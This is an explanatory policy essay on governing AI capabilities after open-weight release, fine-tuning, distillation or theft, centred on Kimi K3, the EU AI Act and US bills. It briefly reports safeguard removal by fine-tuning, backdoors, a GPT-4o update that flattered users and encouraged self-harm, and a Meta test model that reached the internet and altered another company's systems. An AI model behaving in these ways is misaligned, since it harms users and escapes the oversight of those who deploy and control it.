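# Regulating AI capabilities when developers and downstream modifiers are beyond direct control

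## How an AI capability passes out of its developer's control

Large AI models such as GPT, Claude and Kimi write software, find security flaws in it and answer expert questions about biology and chemistry. The most direct way to govern these abilities is to regulate the company that trained the model. While only that company runs the model, it can monitor use, refuse customers, correct faults and shut the service down, and a government with authority over the company can order it to do so. Much of this power is lost when outsiders obtain a copy of the model, and more is lost when the company or the outsiders are in another country. The government's remaining options are to place legal duties on the people who build, alter, offer and use models, or to restrict access to the models, to the chips that train and run them, and to the outputs that others could use to copy them.

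### Weights, fine-tuning and the chain of actors

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict and generate text. The weights store much of what the model has learned. Training is expensive, but the finished weights are a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy. American companies generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, so people who use these hosted models through an app never possess them. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for anyone to download.

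Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases developers describe as open leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild these models from scratch. The missing parts matter less to a regulator than the weights, because the weights are what a person needs to run and change the model.

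The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, in which a training algorithm adjusts the finished model's weights to fit a comparatively small set of new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts to improve its drafting. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose.

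An AI model may pass through several parties before it reaches users. The original developer trains the model. A host, such as the website Hugging Face, stores and distributes it. A modifier fine-tunes the model, merges it with another or connects it to new tools, and may upload the resulting derivative for others to alter again. A deployer puts the original or the derivative into a product or uses it in its own work. One company can have several of these roles. Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that it had based its latest product on an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Anysphere was therefore a deployer, and also a modifier to the extent that it altered the model.

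A developer usually coordinates the supply chain of a hosted model. Open-weight models more often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across borders. Casper and colleagues conclude that any single party along the way can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue), and that it is hard to determine who should be held responsible for any resulting harm.

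### Four ways out

Publishing the weights is the most complete way to give up control. The developer of a hosted model can check who its customers are, monitor them for misuse, enforce its rules of use, and patch or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have offered a corrected file but could not have made anyone install it. When a host stops distributing a model, the model becomes much harder to find, but existing copies keep working and their holders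 can pass them on. Holders can also switch off any filter the developer supplied with the weights. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made a similar point about GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. It wrote that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on them using its own machines, and the customer uses the altered version through the same service. The weights stay with the developer, which can inspect the examples, monitor the altered model and delete it. This route therefore leaves a regulator more options than any other. But the developer no longer has sole control over how the model behaves, and researchers have shown that customers can use such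 services to tamper with a model.

Distillation also leaves the original weights where they are, but it produces an imitation of the model elsewhere. A person or company sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the original as a teacher and the copy as a student, which reproduces the teacher's behaviour without the same training. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the technique alone is not a sign of wrongdoing. A developer that suspects unauthorised copying can close the accounts involved if it can find them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AP that separating such copying from ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack." Once the student model exists, the teacher's developer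 has no technical control over it.

An intruder or disloyal employee who steals a model's weights can do everything with them that a lawful downloader can, and the developer may not even know that the copy exists. But thieves have reasons not to share the weights, so the number of holders may stay small enough for police or intelligence services to pursue, which is hardly possible after a public release.

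| Route | What the outsider obtains | What the developer can still do | What the developer can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | A full copy | Run its own service; issue new versions; set licence terms | Identify or monitor other people's users; impose updates; withdraw existing copies |
| Fine-tuning on a hosted model | Use of an altered version | Check the customer; inspect the examples; monitor, update or delete the version | Decide alone how the model behaves |
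| Distillation | A separate model that imitates the original | Check, monitor and cut off the accounts that collect answers | Monitor, update or withdraw the imitation |
| Theft | A full copy, perhaps unnoticed | Run its own service; go to the police and the courts | Monitor, update or withdraw the stolen copy |

### Duties and restrictions

A legal duty, such as testing a model before release or keeping a product from giving certain kinds of help, has effect only within a state's legal reach, meaning its practical ability to enforce the duty against a particular person. The state needs jurisdiction over that person, a way to detect a breach, and a penalty severe enough to matter. It usually has all three for a large company with offices and customers in the country. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home may be within the jurisdiction but still escape enforcement, because nobody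 sees what happens on a private machine. A foreign laboratory's releases are often public and easy to examine, but a fine may have little effect if the laboratory has no assets or business in the country.

Private licences face the same limits. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly used the models anyway. Özcan and colleagues conclude that the technical accessibility of weights is a more pressing concern than their legal terms. An alleged breach of contract cannot show that every legal duty would fail. A government has investigators and penalties that Meta lacks, but it would still have to find the users and be able to enforce the law against them.

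An access restriction is a rule or technical barrier that limits who can obtain a model, run it, or get what is needed to build one. It can work without anybody tracking what each user does, but only if the model or its inputs must pass through a point that the state or a cooperative company controls. For a hosted model, that point is the developer's own service. Published weights pass through a host on the first day, but after that people can get them from any server or hard drive that holds a copy. Chip sales are easier to restrict because chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five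 more countries.

Most access restrictions impose a legal duty on suppliers, such as chip exporters or hosts. The state therefore needs legal reach over only a few suppliers instead of every modifier and user. However, people look for ways around the restrictions, and restricting an input may only slow them down. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would be a substantial delay, though the forecast is the company's own.

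### The release of Kimi K3

These questions became pressing in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot launched a model called Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), according to the launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026). *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) called it the largest open-weight model so far. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), small enough to fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

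At launch, K3 was close behind the best American models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models across many benchmarks, ranked it third with a score of 57, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the last two. The gap was wider in hacking, the capability that most worried Washington. The British and American government institutes that test AI models had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at such tasks. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how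 K3 would do against well-protected targets.

The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore reflect what the models can do, and they understate K3's performance relative to the guarded versions that the American companies offer to the public.

Publishing the weights also spread K3 further than Moonshot could have alone. Within three days of the launch, demand had exhausted the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions. Willison recorded that on the day the weights came out, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Chan told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. He added that American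 export controls on chips, in force since 2022, make this strategy more attractive to Chinese laboratories.

The model's size still gives regulators some leverage. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models use, and few private individuals own close to that many. Most people will use the model through a company with a data centre. Some of those companies are American, including NVIDIA, which offers K3 on a trial service, and Databricks, which sells access to Moonshot's models. But Feng reports that Alibaba and a computing platform built on Huawei chips have also made their hardware compatible with K3, so the United States has only partial control over access.

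Moonshot's licence gives governments another way to regulate K3. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Providers of earlier Kimi models could download the weights and start selling without dealing with the company. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by the technology newsletter Interconnected, doubts that courts would clearly let the government forbid that, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. A signed contract is plainly a transaction, so the Commerce Department could try to block it on national security grounds, and sanctions could forbid it. The contracts can also require providers to impose duties on their customers. Databricks forbids its customers to use Kimi models, their derivatives or their outputs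 to build competing products. That clause protects Moonshot's business, but a safety clause could be passed on in the same way. Neither clause would bind a company that downloads K3 for internal use, since it needs no agreement.

Within days of K3's launch, reports appeared that the US government might ban Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several measures in 2025. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. A source told Axios that this would in effect cut off American access to the models. Another was an executive order that would have placed a duty on deployers, letting US companies run Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials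 also considered a security warning and rules to protect domestic supply chains. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these plans, but K3's launch revived them.

Politics played a part in this, as did legal doubt. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By late July a possible ban was the main topic of discussion in the AI industry, according to Fortune (2026), and several of the industry's leading figures had publicly opposed one. The administration meanwhile accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and said sanctions were "on the table." Its August framework for voluntary testing before release expressly left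 published open models unrestricted, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the administration's approach to Chinese models as far from resolved. By mid-October the administration had still taken no Entity List action over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), and the chip rule came a month later.

Proposals for what governments should do fall into five groups. Some would place legal duties on the original developer before release, while the weights are still in one place, and others would place the main duties on those who modify, deploy and use models. Supporters of access restrictions want to control who can obtain models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) combines this with duties before release, proposing that any model, Chinese or American, should have to pass safety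 tests to enter the US market. Defenders of open models would keep them available and focus on protecting likely targets, and a fifth group would concentrate on chips and large-scale distillation. The disagreement depends largely on four questions of fact: whether safeguards still work and safety test results remain valid after someone has modified a model, whether the law can reach developers and modifiers abroad, whether access restrictions hold, and how much time those restrictions provide and for whom.

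## The case for binding the original developer before release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can add safeguards, postpone the release, offer the model only as a hosted service or abandon it, and its choice affects every copy. Supporters of duties on the original developer conclude that governments should regulate before release, because afterward they can no longer influence all the copies at once.

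Developers are also few and easy to find. Training an advanced model takes so much money and so many chips that a regulator can identify nearly every company capable of it. Modifiers need far less money. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a figure of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently altered versions of other models. It also reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

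The original developer also usually knows the model best. It has the training data, the earlier versions and the staff who built them, while a modifier may know little about why the model behaves as it does. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. A modifier with a duty to preserve those safeguards might not know that they had failed.

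A developer that publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot did with K3, gains customers, reputation and outside computing capacity, but strangers bear most of the harm if someone uses the model to attack them. Without a legal duty, the developer has little financial reason to take that harm into account.

### Three ways to deal with modification

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compared three policies for addressing the risk that modifiers will remove safeguards or add dangerous capabilities. A government could regulate modifiers directly, or require original developers to reduce the risk from later modification. It could also pass no new rules, and instead publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, applies to modified models. Williams and colleagues focus on the EU and the UK and assume that both will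 regulate original developers in some way, so they argue only about how far those developers' duties should extend.

Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority act against the person who made a model dangerous, and honest modifiers would know what the state expects of them. But it would bring thousands of small companies and individuals under supervision. Compliance costs would burden start-ups most, and some modifiers would ignore the rules because they did not expect to be caught. Modifiers who work through a hosted service might not have enough access to test the model properly.

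An advantage of tort law is that nobody needs to predict the harm, and developers pay only for harm that happens. However, victims know much less than developers about how a model works, so they would struggle to prove that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused their injury. Courts also develop new doctrines slowly, and no company could pay for the worst harms, such as an epidemic. Voluntary guidance is quick to issue, but many modifiers have neither the resources nor a strong reason to follow it.

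The remaining option is to require original developers to guard against modification. A law could require them to check the identity of customers who want to fine-tune a model, limit what those customers may change, monitor the results, and state in the licence which modifications are dangerous. It could also require a "buffer" in the safety case, the developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. With a buffer, the argument must still hold if somebody later makes the model somewhat more capable. Several developers already take such steps, so a law would mainly require the others to do the same.

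Williams and colleagues expect such duties to be necessary. They recommend at least voluntary guidance, and they want any law on original developers to make them account for likely modifications. A limited group of modifiers would face duties later if modified models continued to cause harm despite these measures. Starting with developers adds no new class of regulated people, which is the main attraction of this order. Its main weakness is that the regulator could not act directly against a reckless modifier. A company could even set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

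As the article acknowledges, the case for this order is weaker for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because customer checks, monitoring and limits on fine-tuning work only on a hosted service. A duty on the developer of an open-weight model must therefore rely on testing, safeguards trained into the weights, a safety margin and, if those are inadequate, a decision not to publish the weights.

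### Mandatory testing

During the July 2026 debate over Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, opposed a ban and proposed mandatory testing before release. It argued that legitimate American businesses are not the likely attackers and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. The requirement would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. Tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Anthropic argued that open weights can carry more risk than hosted models, but that the size of the risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance."

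Some people accused Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, of trying to suppress cheaper open competitors. That accusation does not refute the proposal, since the tests would cover Anthropic's own models too. A more serious difficulty, which Anthropic itself raised, is that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's agreement. Anthropic thinks China may agree because it also has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

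The proposal also leaves open what should happen when a model fails. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Requiring the risk to be imminent is a particular problem for open-weight models, because the harm may become imminent only after someone modifies the model, many months after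 the government could have blocked its release.

OpenAI, which also earns most of its money from hosted models, asked Congress in September for mandatory rules based on capability, including an evaluation that models must pass before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). So two leading American developers accept the principle of testing before release.

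### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act already binds original developers, including those based outside the EU. Under European Commission guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act's duties for these models apply to the company that places the model on the EU market under its own name. Offering the weights for download counts as placing the model on the market, as does selling access to a hosted service.

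A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before release. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

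Open-source models enjoy an exemption, but only from some of the duties and only below the level of systemic risk:

| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with open-source exemption | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
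| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Test the model, then assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and misuse | No | No | Yes |

The exemption also depends on the licence. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, and must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model without charge. Moonshot's licence for K3 would probably fail this condition because it requires separate agreements with larger providers. The Commission would also have grounds to treat K3 as a systemic-risk model, whatever its training compute, because its capabilities are close to those of the best American models.

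The EU assigns duties according to a model's capability, whether or not its weights are public, as supporters of duties before release would want. But several of the duties fit hosted models better. A developer can protect weights from theft only until it publishes them, and it will hear of few incidents on machines it cannot monitor. For an open-weight model, the important duty is to test for risks and reduce them before publication. Modifiers rarely share that duty, because the Commission treats them as providers only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

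The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Its guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice may interpret the Act differently.

### The American review and the bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The administration has published little about how the reviews work, but they apparently leave out open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the omission partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association against restrictions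 on open models. MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to excuse them from a safety review.

He uses Meta's Muse Spark as an example. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the review covers only closed models, version 1.2 will receive less scrutiny than version 1.1, even though Meta can switch off version 1.1 but can never recall version 1.2 once its weights are published.

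Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, in some cases within minutes. MacCarthy rightly answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, but the developer of a hosted model can look for customers who do this and close their accounts. A better reason to test open models is that evaluators can measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and the developer can use the result to decide whether to publish the weights at all. MacCarthy accepts that a review has force only if the government can keep failing models off the market. He would make passing the review a condition of access to the American market, partly to give China a reason to cooperate.

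Congress had three major AI bills before it in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, whose main sponsor is now Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. But the version introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), addresses open weights in its definitions. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. A "substantial modification" is a change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the bill lists the release of weights as an example. If K3 fell within the bill,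 Moonshot could not have relied entirely on its assessment of the hosted service when it published the weights 11 days later.

The July text covers derivatives indirectly, without a separate category for them. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that a developer's deployment will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or to more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer that publishes weights would arguably have to consider what foreseeable modifications could do. The text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether someone who adds a little training to another company's frontier model also becomes a frontier developer.

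The bill's heavier duties depend on the developer's size. According to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed verification organisation to assess their risk controls. These tiers spare small companies, but they suit open-weight models poorly. A laboratory with a modest budget could publish the weights of a very capable model without facing the most demanding assessment, even though that release would be harder to reverse than a larger company's hosted service.

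Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before an advanced model is released, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice. A licence has an advantage for open-weight models because the developer must wait for a decision before release, when a refusal can still keep the weights from being distributed.

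The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or offered them to others. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The effect on open models depends on how far that liability extends. A developer liable for every derivative could have to pay for the conduct of a system a stranger has retrained, but if liability covers only the model as released, a victim may have nobody to sue except an unknown modifier. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. At the recent pace of releases, developers could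 publish several generations of open weights in that time.

### California's earlier attempt

In 2024, California's legislature tried to make developers responsible for derivatives of their models by passing SB 1047. According to a legislative committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess risks, implement reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have created a state agency to supervise developers and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

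These duties would have extended to the bill's "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone else had fine-tuned with a limited amount of computing power. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and these derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. A modifier would have become the developer only if it spent more than $10 million and used a very large amount of computing power on fine-tuning.

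Critics said this punished developers for other people's acts. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that the bill would make them act defensively and would damage open-source work. Some of the criticism concerned early drafts, which seemed to require developers to be able to shut down copies they did not hold. The legislature later limited that duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering where people used them. But he agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe.

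SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the focus on original developers but dropped most of the power over releases. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must also publish reports on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. The law has no rule on derivatives, no general ban on unreasonably risky releases and no new supervisory agency. It has nonetheless become a template. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the main duties in a June 2026 draft federal law, which developed into the FRONTIER Act, largely mirrored those in the state laws. Other lawmakers have returned to SB 1047's approach. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*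 (2026).

### Unforeseen modifications

Li's point about prediction remains a serious objection to any duty that covers derivatives. Williams and colleagues concede that no developer can anticipate and analyse every modification. They cite work by Davidson and colleagues on techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it new tools or letting it choose among several attempted answers. Most of the techniques improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. People unknown to the developer may therefore make a model considerably more capable within a year of its passing its tests.

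However, a legal duty need not require perfect foresight. The most worrying modification, fine-tuning a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, is predictable, and a developer can try it before release. The developer can also test known techniques for adding capabilities and leave a safety margin for better ones. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, so neither would have made a developer responsible for a technique that nobody could have foreseen.

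These replies work well for hosted models, where a developer that has underestimated a risk can tighten its controls later. With open weights, the margin has to last as long as people use the model, and nobody knows how large it should be. A cautious regulator might demand so much margin that no highly capable model could pass. The strength of these replies therefore depends on how well pre-release tests predict what modifiers later achieve.

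### The fear of liability

Even a duty limited to reasonable care could discourage useful releases. Publishing weights often brings the developer little direct income, while a lawsuit over somebody else's misuse could be ruinous. A company may therefore keep a harmless model private because its lawyers cannot rule out a claim. Williams and colleagues warn that developers might prohibit modification altogether, which would prevent some misuse but also block much legitimate work and strengthen companies that are already dominant. They also found surprisingly few verifiable examples of serious harm from modified models in 2025, though they suggest this may be partly because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

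Supporters of duties before release answer that the law would not cover most open models. The EU exemption, the thresholds in the American bills and Anthropic's proposal all spare less capable models to some degree. A duty to test, unlike liability for whatever happens afterwards, also has a cost that a developer can estimate in advance, and a developer able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford it. The FRONTIER Act would let assessors weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks, so a developer could argue that the benefits justify publication.

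The remaining disagreement is about highly capable models that may or may not be dangerous. Nobody has good evidence of how many of these releases a duty would prevent. SB 1047 never took effect, so its critics' predictions went untested, and SB 53 imposes too little liability to test them. Williams and colleagues say the economic effects of such rules still need research. A legislature could reduce the deterrent to release by protecting developers that tested properly and by making modifiers liable for the dangers they add, if victims or the state could find them.

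## The case for binding those who modify, deploy and use models

The company that trains a model determines much of what it can do, but other people decide whether to connect it to a hospital's records, retrain it to write malware or let it delete files without approval. Supporters of duties on modifiers, deployers and users argue that these decisions lead most directly to harm, so the people who make them should be held responsible for the result.

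Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, defended this view in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay published on his website, dri.es, in the summer of 2026. He supports open weights and argues that publishing them divides up powers that the developer of a hosted model normally keeps. The original developer controls the model's training, testing and release. A site that hosts model files controls what it tells visitors about a model's origin and which security checks it runs on uploads. The company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. Users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

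These divisions matter, for example, when a coding assistant's model might generate a command that would erase a customer's database. Whether the command runs depends on the permissions the assistant's makers gave it and on the access rules of the computer and the database. The people who set those permissions can prevent the accident without changing the model, but the original developer cannot intervene if it published the weights.

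Buytaert compares this arrangement to road safety. Governments set standards for car manufacturers, license drivers and limit how much they may drink. Many American states also let victims sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer who went on to hurt someone. Williams and colleagues describe a similar division of duties in aviation. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft, for example by fitting new wingtips to save fuel, must first test how the change affects the whole aircraft and obtain a supplemental certificate.

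Under this principle, original developers would still have to test their models and make responsible decisions about release. But Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he expected one to be eventually.

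Buytaert's principle works well when several responsible organisations handle a model in turn. It is much less useful against a criminal who downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and runs it privately. That person is modifier, deployer and user at once, and will ignore a duty to keep logs or ask for approval. Buytaert accepts that for a sufficiently dangerous model, release could be the last point at which anyone has meaningful control.

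Honest modifiers can also lack the control that the principle assumes. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Supply Chains* that a company may be unable to reverse an earlier developer's choice, however it adapts the model. Its only remedy may be to switch suppliers. A law that made such a company responsible for every fault in its product would hold it responsible for faults it could not control.

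### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider, the company that must meet the duties on general-purpose models. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

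A modifier may have no way to know or estimate the original figure. In that case the Commission substitutes a third of the compute threshold for the relevant class of model, which is 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The modifier's duties also depend on the class:

| | Original model without systemic risk | Original model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
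| Usual threshold | One third of the original training compute | One third of the original training compute |
| Fallback threshold | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Document the modification | Yes | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content, for the new data only | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission; test the model and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | No | Yes |

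A worked example shows how high the threshold is. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. A modifier would have to use more than a third of the total, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, to become a provider. Now suppose that someone fine-tunes all the weights on 10 million tokens, about as much text as several dozen novels:

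6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is 500,000 times less than the threshold. To cross it, the modifier would need to train the model on more than five trillion tokens. Even the fallback threshold, which is lower in this case, would require about 1.4 trillion.

The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute when the model is larger, so a single fixed limit would have caught minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

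The Commission set a high threshold for modifications partly because it thinks the provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably anticipate how a modification on this scale will change the risks, so the modifier should assess them. Another reason is economic. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, for its article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened". The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its test, but it expects the number to grow as modifiers use more compute and says it may change its approach.

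Compute measures the amount of training, not its purpose. The 10 million tokens in the example could be legal contracts or sample answers that teach the model to comply with requests for malware. Both would leave the modifier equally far below the threshold, and removing safeguards usually takes very little training. Some important changes need almost no training. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites Hacker and Holweg's argument that the one-third measure may miss knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which adjusts its internal signals while it runs. Connecting a model to a web browser or other tools may involve no training.

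The European Commission has left itself some room to act, because compute is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. A person who removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model with a few hours of fine-tuning has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly. But the Commission's *General FAQ* tells modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than one third of the original model's training compute. After that assurance, a modifier below that threshold would have good reason to object if the Commission acted against them.

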